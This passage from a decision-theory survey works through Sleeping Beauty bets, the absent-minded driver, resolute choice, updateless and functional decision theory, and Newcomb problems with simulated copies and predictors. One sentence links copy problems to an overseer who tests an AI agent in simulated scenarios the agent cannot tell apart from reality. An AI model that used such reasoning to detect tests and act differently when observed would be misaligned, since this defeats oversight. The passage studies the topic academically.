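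Beauty could instead change her beliefs by treating white and black wakings as one class that excludes grey ones. Her credence that Tuesday's room is grey would then be ½, so the bet would be worth −3 and she would refuse it. Conitzer doubts that anyone could justify excluding the grey wakings without mentioning that they come with no bet, and it would be strange if her credences depended on whether a waking comes with a bet.

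The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks, and she accepts the bets even if she knows his whole plan. This counts against another possible reply, that a sure loss doesn't show irrationality in someone whose memory has been tampered with. Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss. Two Beauties with the same psychology share a bank account, and one wakes whenever the room would have been white, the other whenever it would have been black. Each assumes that the other will choose as she does, and together they lose 2. Conitzer admits that it is less clear whether a sure loss for two people shows that either is irrational.

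## Adopting the whole policy in advance

Beauty loses 2 for certain in Conitzer's coloured rooms because she decides about the second bet after she wakes. She avoids this sure loss if she compares complete policies before the experiment and sticks to the best one. At that point, accepting the second bet only in white rooms has an expected value of ¼ × (9 + 9 − 24) = −1.5. Accepting it only in black rooms has the same expected value, and accepting it in both has an expected value of −3. She therefore takes the first bet, which has an expected value of 1, and refuses the second wherever she wakes, so she either wins 22 or loses 20.

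Under resolute choice, updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and then acts on it. The theories differ on why the agent should still follow the policy when the time comes to act.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as a way to deal with plans an agent will later be tempted to drop. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start, then follows it because of that earlier decision, even when it would choose differently if it decided afresh. A myopic agent adopts the same plan but drops it as soon as something else looks better. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and considers only plans it expects to follow.

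If a driver who has no coin and follows causal decision theory (CDT) plans to continue, leaving looks better at each exit, with an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1. The myopic driver therefore leaves at the first exit and gets 0. The sophisticated driver foresees this, but he would also abandon a plan to leave, so he has no plan he can rely on. If he expects to end up with 0, he would pay someone 0.5 to lock his steering wheel so that he has to drive straight on. The resolute driver continues past both exits and gets 1 without paying anyone.

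McClennen used fees of this kind to argue against sophisticated choice. A chapter of his book, *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), addresses the reply that agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. If that is true, the resolute driver behaves just like the myopic one and cannot get the payoff of 1. The experiment by Levati and colleagues gives this reply some support, since people with no means of committing themselves often departed from their plans. Bermúdez (2010) objects instead that resolute choice seems compelling from a standpoint where it cannot guide action. The driver sees the case for continuing while he is in the bar, but he has to act later, at the exit.

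Resolute choice matters most to a driver who cannot randomise, because he has to turn down an apparent gain of 1 at each exit. If he can randomise and continues with probability 2/3, leaving and continuing have the same causal value at each exit, so he isn't tempted to change his plan.

He also has to remember his plan, which he may be able to do even if he forgets everything else. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a decision maker who cannot memorise a detailed report but can remember the decision he based on it. They compare this to an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send the order to fire.

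### Updateless decision theory

A driver who wakes up at an exit without having made a plan cannot resolutely follow one. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong, covers this case too. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities it had before it observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes for its present observation. The agent can make this calculation in the bar or at the exit and get the same answer.

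Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) presents the problem as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure, S, once for each exit he reaches. The program first gives S a random string, *i*. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise the program calls S again with a second random string, *j*. The payoff is then 4 if S returns "exit" and 1 if it doesn't. S chooses its response to each possible string to maximise the average payoff over all values of *i* and *j*. The best rule is to return "exit" for one third of the strings.

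To check this, suppose there are only three strings and S exits on one of them. Of the nine equally likely pairs, the driver exits at the first call in three, gets home in two and ends up at the motel in four. The average payoff is (3 × 0 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 1)/9 = 4/3.

To model a driver who cannot randomise, Dai removes *i* and *j*. S then returns the same answer at both exits. The payoff is 0 for "exit" and 1 for "continue", so S returns "continue". Giving both calls the same string, like restarting a pseudorandom generator from one seed, doesn't help, because S still returns the same answer at both exits.

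In all these versions, the driver makes the same calculation on the road as in the bar, so his plan and his act cannot conflict. But choosing the policy in advance does not reduce the advantage of randomising, because his best expected payoff is still 1 without fresh random inputs and 4/3 with them.

One commenter on Dai's post thought the example refuted Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that making a randomised algorithm deterministic can always improve it. It does if we hold the driver's memory and observations fixed, but if he could remember a single bit, he would do better with that than with any coin. Another commenter agreed that UDT gives the right answer but pointed out that it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit, so "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying".

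Because UDT compares whole policies, it also avoids a weakness of the causal and evidential checks. In the left-right tree, "left both times" passes both checks, but an updateless agent compares all four policies and goes right both times. Dai's first version of UDT chose the response to one observation at a time, and a 2010 revision made the agent choose all its responses together. Finding the best policy can still be as hard as Section 4 described.

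### A test that tempts the driver to change his policy

In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein devised a test for procedures that compute a rational policy. The driver runs such a procedure at each exit, then types Y to carry out its answer or N to erase the procedure and follow some other policy from then on.

Suppose the driver has no coin, the procedure's answer is "always continue", and the replacement is "always leave". If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, he gives each exit credence ½. Typing N then seems to be worth 2, and typing Y only 1. If he does have a coin, the best randomised policy also gives him a reason to type N. The only policy that never does is the one from the last section that continues with probability 4/9.

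An updateless driver rejects the assumption about his earlier answer. He faces the same question at every exit, so a policy of typing N takes effect at the first one. That policy is therefore worth 0 to the driver without a coin, and no replacement can be worth more than 4/3 to the driver with one, so both have good reason to type Y.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that every choice that depends on the same function changes with it. The driver's choices at the two exits come from one function, so he compares continuing at both, worth 1, with leaving at both, worth 0.

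Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* discusses the driver's problem in terms of "logical decision theory", a family that includes both UDT and FDT. In many problems its supporters discuss, a predictor links the agent's choice to something else, but here the link comes only from the driver's poor memory. If he can use a coin, he maximises the ex ante formula by continuing with probability 2/3. According to Arbital, logical decision theorists find it strange that anyone would expect the reasonable choice to differ from the optimal policy, or to need separate reasoning.

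To reach 2/3, the driver has to judge the policy from the start of the trip as well as link the two choices. If he assumes that both exits get the same coin but still weighs the outcomes by thirding credences, he prefers to continue with a probability of about 0.53, like the thirder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) in the last section. Without a coin, judging from the start and judging from an exit give the same answer, because continuing at both exits beats leaving at both from either standpoint.

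### When a causal agent agrees with the policy

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved a connection between UDT and CDT for agents with memoryless policies like those in Section 4, in environments with a finite expected number of steps.

Every updateless policy in such an environment is also a CDT policy under generalised thirding. The proof applies the argument from Section 6 to this setting. If some action had a higher causal value than one the policy uses, taking it slightly more often would raise the ex ante value. A commenter noted that Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper contains the result.

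The step in the proof that uses the words "slightly more often" requires randomised policies. A deterministic agent can only replace one action with another at every visit, and the calculation for small changes doesn't cover a change that large. Taylor suggests viewing UDT as CDT with thirding plus some way of ensuring that the resulting policy is the best one overall. That view doesn't fit the driver without a coin, since neither of his policies passes the causal test.

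In a comment on Taylor's proof, Caspar Oesterheld extended the idea to EDT with double halving. That result also holds for deterministic policies, as explained in the last section.

Another commenter asked why the agent should update on its observation at all, since ruling out courses of events without that observation is at best wasted effort and at worst stops the agent from coordinating its choices across different observations. Oesterheld agreed that an agent needs the ex ante standpoint to have consistent preferences over whole policies. A third commenter listed reasons to prefer the updateless policy over others that pass the causal test, including that the approach generalises better to problems without randomisation. The absent-minded driver problem supports this.

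### Two agents at two exits

Some writers think the conflict between plan and act comes from describing the problem badly. Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) that no information set should contain more than one decision point on the same path. In his model, which Huck and Müller tested in the laboratory, two agents share the driver's payoffs and chance decides which one faces the first exit. If one exits and the other continues, they get 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2.

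| | Other agent continues | Other agent leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This agent continues | 1 | 2 |
| This agent leaves | 2 | 0 |

If the other agent continues with probability *c*, continuing is worth 2 − *c* and leaving is worth 2*c*. These are equal at *c* = 2/3, so the only equilibrium in which both agents follow the same policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is also the ex ante optimum.

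Without a coin, one agent leaves and the other continues in every equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver in the original problem cannot achieve the resulting payoff of 2. "Always continue" is not an equilibrium, because either agent would raise the payoff from 1 to 2 by leaving. Gilboa's model therefore supports the ex ante optimum as a target for a driver with a coin, but gives a driver without one no policy he can use.

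In the same 1997 symposium, Joseph Halpern kept the single driver but assumed that he reconsiders his plan only at the first exit. The driver faces the same problem there as in the bar, so he keeps to the ex ante optimum whether or not he can randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to justify. They ask why a driver who is content with his plan should conclude that he is at the first exit, even if a driver who wants to change it may conclude this.

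In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that the driver evaluates his strategies differently on the road but denies that this gives him a reason to abandon his plan. As Milano and Perea (2024) explain the argument in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, the driver at an exit realises that he may already have passed the other one. He may therefore no longer be able to carry out a whole strategy, so he faces a different question from the one he answered in the bar.

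This keeps the ex ante optimum as the target, and it gives a driver with a coin a reason not to swap it for a coin with different odds. It helps a driver without a coin less, because he is tempted to leave only at the exit he has reached, and he can do that whichever exit it is. To keep going, he needs another reason, such as a resolution or the evidence his choice gives about what he does at the other exit.

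### A driver who should change his mind

Milano and Perea argue that the driver should choose differently on the road. They offer two models, the first of which changes the story so that the driver sometimes fails to notice an exit and drives past even if he planned to leave. If this happens independently with probability *m* at each exit, planning to leave is worth 4*m*(1 − *m*) + *m*² = 4*m* − 3*m*², which is the driver's usual formula with lapses in place of a coin. Planning to leave is better than continuing if *m* is between 1/3 and 1, and its value reaches 4/3 at *m* = 2/3.

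In this model, the driver chooses deterministically, and his lapses randomise his route. When he notices an exit, he learns only that he won't miss both. Missing both would have taken him to the motel under either plan, so learning this doesn't change which plan is better. The ex ante optimum is still the right target, but the model provides no randomisation for a driver who notices every exit. For him *m* is 0, and he should continue.

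The second model keeps the original story and divides the trip into two periods. The driver is uncertain both about where the trip will end and about which period it is now. He starts by treating the two periods as equally likely for each ending. When he sees an exit, he can rule out one combination, in which it is the second period and he has already left for the disastrous area. If he continues with probability *c*, his credences become

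- 2*c*²/(1 + *c*) for the motel;
- 2*c*(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*) for home;
- (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*) for the disastrous area.

Compared with the view from the bar, the two endings that involve a second exit now count double. This gives the formula Schwarz obtained by combining EDT with thirding, so the best *c* is again about 0.53 (exactly √(7/3) − 1). Milano and Perea say that their result does not depend on EDT, but it does depend on how the driver updates. If he moved all the probability of the excluded combination to the disastrous area in the first period, he would get 2/3 again.

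Milano and Perea defend their way of updating with a sure-loss argument. Suppose a driver continues with probability 2/3, and his credence that he gets past the first exit stays at 2/3 once he is on the road. In the bar, he accepts a bet that wins 18 if he gets past it and loses 24 otherwise. At each exit, he accepts a bet that loses 10 if he gets past the first exit and wins 22 otherwise. If he gets past it, he takes the second bet twice and ends up with 18 − 20 = −2. If he doesn't, he ends up with 22 − 24 = −2. A driver who updates as they recommend has a credence of 4/5 instead and refuses the second bet. They prove that no other way of updating protects him from every pair of bets like this.

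The proof supports the credences but not the probability of 0.53. When the driver evaluates a bet at an exit, he counts only what he gains from accepting it there, but when he chooses *c*, he counts repeated visits twice, as in the last section. A commenter on Dai's post derived 0.53 in 2009 and rejected it because a trip past both exits involves two decisions "but pays off only once". Aumann and colleagues use the same credences but change one act at a time, and get 2/3.

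Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is right for a driver who must fix his policy in the bar. If he can choose on the road, they think he should use 0.53 and cannot rationally commit himself to either number beforehand. But a driver who uses 0.53 on every trip averages about 1.28, compared with 1.33 for one who keeps to 2/3. If he cares about how his trips turn out, the ex ante optimum of 2/3 still seems the better target.

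This disagreement disappears for a driver who cannot randomise. He is certain to reach the motel at *c* = 1 and the disastrous area at *c* = 0. Since each policy has only one possible ending, counting some endings double makes no difference, so he continues and gets 1, as he would have planned. Chance moves in the game can bring the disagreement back even when the agent cannot randomise, as they did for the thirder who pressed Right in Shaw's Waking Game.

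## Problems with copies and predictors

In the problems so far, agents couldn't tell their choices apart because they forgot the earlier ones. A copy of the agent creates the same structure without any loss of memory. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of an agent in a simulation of a choice to find out what the agent will do. If the simulation is good enough, the agent can't tell whether it is the copy or the original. In the decision tree, the copy chooses first and the original second, and both decision points belong to one information set. Every path enters this set twice, as the driver's path to the motel does, so the problem involves absentmindedness.

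*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) makes this connection for AI agents. The overseer's test in Section 3 is one such problem, and Tewolde and colleagues (2026) extend it to overseers who test the agent in several scenarios.

### Newcomb's problem with a copy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent box containing 1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put 1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent one-boxes, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Under causal decision theory (CDT), as most people apply it, the agent two-boxes, because nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box.

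Now suppose that the predictor works by running one copy of the agent. Let *x* be the probability of one-boxing. The copy one-boxes with probability *x*, which puts the million in the box, and the original two-boxes with probability 1 − *x*, which adds 1,000. So

V(x) = 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000 + 999,000x.

The expected payoff rises linearly with the probability of one-boxing, so always one-boxing is best and the randomisation gap is zero. A path visits the information set twice, but each visit contributes separately to the payoff, as in Sleeping Beauty's bets.

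CDT with thirding gives the same answer. The agent has credence ½ that it is the copy, in which case one-boxing causes the predictor to add 1,000,000, and credence ½ that it is the original, in which case one-boxing forgoes 1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500, whatever the agent expects its counterpart to do. This makes one-boxing the only ratifiable policy, whether or not the agent can randomise.

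Radford Neal gave an early version of this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) and worked it out in detail in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). The argument assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious, since otherwise the person could conclude from being conscious that they are the original. It also assumes that the copy cares what the original receives. A copy that doesn't care should act as if it were the original, because its choice matters to it only in that case, and CDT then recommends two-boxing again.

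The argument also works only if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Neal thinks a moderately accurate predictor could instead use statistics about different kinds of people, and that two-boxing is then correct. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even without a copy, the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction if the prediction is sure to match what the agent does.

They also describe a predictor that is only 75% accurate. It tosses a fair coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and runs a copy of the agent on tails. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as Beauty wakes once or twice. A thirder has credence 1/3 in being the copy, and a halfer who divides the credence in tails equally has 1/4. With the usual amounts, both one-box under CDT. The thirder and halfer disagree if the transparent box holds, for example, 400,000. One-boxing still has the higher expected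 payoff in advance, at 750,000 against 650,000. The thirder values one-boxing at about 67,000 more than two-boxing, but the halfer values it at 50,000 less and takes both boxes.

### Three copies that vote

A predictor might run several copies and go with the majority. Neal considers three copies that draw independently. If each one-boxes with probability *p*, at least two do so with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the policy's value is

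V(p) = 1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p).

The best probability of one-boxing, *p*, is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. Randomising helps because a single copy that two-boxes doesn't change the vote, while the original gains $1,000 whenever it two-boxes.

The eight cents are negligible, but an agent that can't randomise has a bigger problem. Suppose it expects always to one-box. If it is one of the three copies, the other two will outvote it whatever it does. If it is the original, which has credence ¼ under thirding, two-boxing gains 1,000. Two-boxing once therefore has an expected gain of 250, so always one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because no single copy can change that vote either. An agent that accepts only ratifiable deterministic policies therefore gets 1,000 instead of a million. An agent that follows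 EDT with double halving gets the million, because it compares one-boxing everywhere with two-boxing everywhere.

### The box that the copy did not take

In Newcomb's problem, the agent does best when the copy and the original act alike. Cooper and colleagues also give a problem in which the agent gains when the copy and the original act differently. The agent can pay 1 to take box 1 or box 2, or it can take nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor runs a copy of it and puts 3 in the box the copy did not take. If the copy takes nothing, the predictor puts the 3 in one of the boxes at random.

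If the copy and the original can randomise independently, the best policy is to choose between the boxes by tossing a fair coin. They then choose different boxes half the time, so the policy's expected payoff is ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5. It is also the only ratifiable policy under CDT with thirding.

Without independent draws, the copy and the original always do the same thing. An agent that takes a box then gets the empty one and loses 1, so the best policy is to take nothing, which is worth 0. The table shows how CDT with thirding evaluates each policy.

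| Policy the agent expects to follow | Value in advance | Gain from the best single departure if it is the original | The same if it is the copy | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Take box 1 (or box 2) | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent fair coin between the boxes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy of taking nothing isn't ratifiable, because taking a box looks better on balance to an agent that expects to take nothing. If the agent is the original, the copy took nothing, so each box has an even chance of holding the 3, and paying 1 for a box has an expected gain of 0.5. If the agent is the copy, its choice decides where the money goes, but this makes no difference because the original won't take a box.

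Changing the agent's beliefs about where it is does not fix this. If its credence in being the original is *s*, departing from the policy seems to gain 0.5*s*, which is positive for every *s* above zero. An agent certain of being the copy would see no gain, but it would then be indifferent and still have no positive reason to take nothing.

Dropping the ratifiability requirement doesn't help either. Suppose the agent thinks its counterpart is at least as likely to choose box 1 as box 2. If the agent is the original, box 2 holds the money with probability at least ½ and is worth buying. If it is the copy, it either wants the money in box 1, and so takes box 2, or is indifferent. By symmetry, an agent with any positive credence in being the original pays for a box, whatever it expects its counterpart to do. An EDT agent compares −1 for buying a box with 0 for taking nothing, and so takes nothing.

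The two draws can also be partly correlated. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the boxes and the two tosses have correlation *r*, the value is 0.5 − 1.5*r*. Taking nothing is better when *r* exceeds 1/3. If the tosses always differed, the value would be 2.

### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Cooper and colleagues adapted this problem from the "Adversarial Offer" of Oesterheld and Conitzer, which uses a prediction instead of an explicit copy. A seller offers two boxes for 1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. The day before, the seller put 3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, so a buyer who takes a box finds 3 in it a quarter of the time and loses 0.25 on average.

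A causal buyer takes one anyway. At least one box is full, so the buyer must think that one of them has at least a ½ probability of holding 3, and that box seems worth at least 0.5 after the price. The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time and puts 2.10 in the boxes instead of 3, the buyer expects to gain at least 0.05 but actually loses 0.055 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for a fee of 0.20. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and can expect to lose 0.25, so he pays the fee, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. If he used causal reasoning on Monday to choose a policy for both days, he would avoid the fee. But choosing a policy doesn't help with the original offer, where he makes only one decision and the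 seller has already predicted it.

The purchase would be profitable if the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, since he would find money half the time. But ordinary CDT gives him no reason to toss it, because he considers tossing only when the boxes look equally good, and then he may just as well pick the first one. A buyer that is a deterministic program can't be unpredictable to a seller who knows its code, because she can run it and see what it does.

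One repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss does not require the buyer to randomise. He could consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its lowest expected value across them. He would then decline both boxes. He would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by 1,000 on every distribution. This seems a reasonable solution for a causal theorist who cannot randomise, though he would have to give up the idea that a rational agent has a single probability distribution.

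### How far the method of copies extends

In the paper with the two-box problem, Cooper and colleagues investigate when beliefs about being a copy can make CDT agree with the ex ante optimal policy. They consider parts of the environment, such as predictors or people similar to the agent, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. If the agent takes an action with probability *p*, such a part takes it with probability F(p). An exact copy has F(p) = p, and Neal's majority vote has F(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

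They count this dependence in a policy's value whether or not it is causal, so their standard is evidential. If a predictor read the agent's choice from its DNA at birth, nothing the adult agent committed to could cause the box to be full, but one-boxing would still be the best policy by that standard.

Their first result is that a fixed number of sampled copies can reproduce F exactly if and only if F is a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. The majority vote meets this condition, since 3p² − 2p³ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When the condition holds, one can add the copies to the tree as extra decision points and apply Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem. Every ex ante optimal policy is then ratifiable under CDT with thirding.

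Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora reasons like Dorothea but is less decisive. Each time she chooses, she acts as if she ran three copies of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Her two choices involve six copies in total, so Dorothea has credence 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea rather than a copy.

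Her best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. Each deterministic policy is worth about 2.08. The best policy is ratifiable, but so are two others, always defecting and cooperating with probability 0.36, and the second of these is the worst policy of all.

This works only if the copies draw independently. If the three copies in a vote shared a single draw, the majority would be that draw, and F(*p*) would be *p* instead of 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

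When F is continuous but isn't a suitable polynomial, sampled copies can still approximate it. The predictor runs many copies, calculates the share that took each action, and applies F to those shares. If the draws are independent, the shares settle near the true probabilities as the number of copies grows. Cooper and colleagues prove that some sequence of ratifiable policies for these approximate problems approaches the set of best policies for the original problem. This guarantee is limited, because in a simple example they can make any policy the limit of ratifiable ones by choosing approximations with small ripples in the right places.

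If F is differentiable, the full result holds again, so every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. The causal test depends only on slopes, so the copies need to match only the slope of F at the policy under test. One can also leave out the copies and weight the agent's credence in being each part of the environment by how strongly that part responds to small changes in the policy. The proof still assumes that once the policies are fixed, each part makes a fresh random draw every time it acts, and the two-box problem shows that this assumption is necessary.

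When F can be discontinuous, no reasonable beliefs are enough. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if the agent would drink with any positive probability. Good wine is worth 1, poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be safe, and so would rather drink it. If it thinks it may be inside the predictor's prediction, it is indifferent, since the real agent won't drink anyway. The proof assumes only that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that exists, thinks its act makes the same act by that copy more likely, and gives no credence to situations that cannot occur. The drinker's own draws are independent here. The problem arises because the predictor responds to the probability itself, and no finite sample of acts can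 always distinguish a tiny probability from zero.

Like Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem, these positive results don't cover an agent that can't randomise.

### Predictors that penalise randomising

Some predictors that read the policy cause no problems. Neal mentions Scott Aaronson's suggestion that the predictor's probability of filling the opaque box should equal the agent's probability of one-boxing. Each policy then has the same value as it would with one independent copy, so always one-boxing is still best.

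Nozick's original rule was harsher and left the opaque box empty for anyone who randomised. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.999 would expect about 999,000 if the predictor ran a single copy, but only 1 under Nozick's rule. Neal considers the rule unmotivated and compares it to a penalty for using logarithms while deliberating. Oesterheld and Conitzer in effect answer this kind of complaint by pointing out that a decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other, even if the toss isn't.

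If the predictor fines every agent that randomises, and the fine is larger than the randomisation gap, a deterministic policy becomes the best. For the original driver, any fine above 1/3 is enough. In the two-box problem, emptying the boxes has the same effect.

| What the predictor does | Value of a fair coin between the boxes | Best policy and its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs one copy that draws independently | 0.5 | The fair coin, 0.5 |
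| Runs one copy that makes the same draw | −1 | Take nothing, 0 |
| Runs four independent copies and leaves both boxes empty if they disagree | −0.81 | Take a box with probability 0.046, about 0.01 |
| Reads the policy and leaves both boxes empty if it is random | −1 | Take nothing, 0 |

The third row is a variant by Cooper and colleagues in which randomising still helps, but only slightly. If the agent rarely takes a box, all four copies usually take nothing, and the predictor then puts 3 in a random box as before. A predictor has to read the policy itself to detect every use of randomisation, because independent copies of an agent that randomises will sometimes all make the same choice.

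In the last row, CDT has no ratifiable policy even for an agent with a perfect coin. If the agent expects to randomise, it expects empty boxes and would rather keep its money. If it expects to take nothing, a box looks worth buying, and if it expects to take one box, it prefers the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who removes the money on seeing the buyer toss a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so a causal buyer picks a box without the coin and loses 0.25 on average, as in the original offer.

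### The driver and Death in Damascus

All these losses involve someone who predicts the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether combining the absentminded driver with Death in Damascus (Section 6) could make a causal agent lose money through memory loss alone.

In that story, a causal agent settles on going to each city with probability ½. Yudkowsky adds a ticket that costs 1 and pays 10 if the agent survives. The agent puts its chance of survival at ½, so it values the ticket at 5 and buys it. But Death knows which city the agent's random choice will pick, so the agent never survives. Afterwards the seller can buy back the worthless ticket for 0.01.

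If Death instead relied on a copy that tossed its own coin, the agent would survive half the time and the ticket would be a bargain. So the loss depends on Death knowing the result of the draw, and the driver's problem has no counterpart to that. Yudkowsky suspected this and guessed that the combination was impossible, but had no proof.

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem supports the guess for an agent with a private coin. Any tickets can be added to the driver's tree as extra actions. If he can refuse them all without losing anything, his best policy is worth at least as much as driving without tickets, and it is ratifiable. This leaves open why a causal agent would settle on that policy when a worse one is also ratifiable. For an agent without a coin, memory loss alone can be enough to cause a certain loss. The Beauty who chose among A, B and C in Section 6 faced no predictor, and her only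 ratifiable deterministic policy lost 1 for certain.
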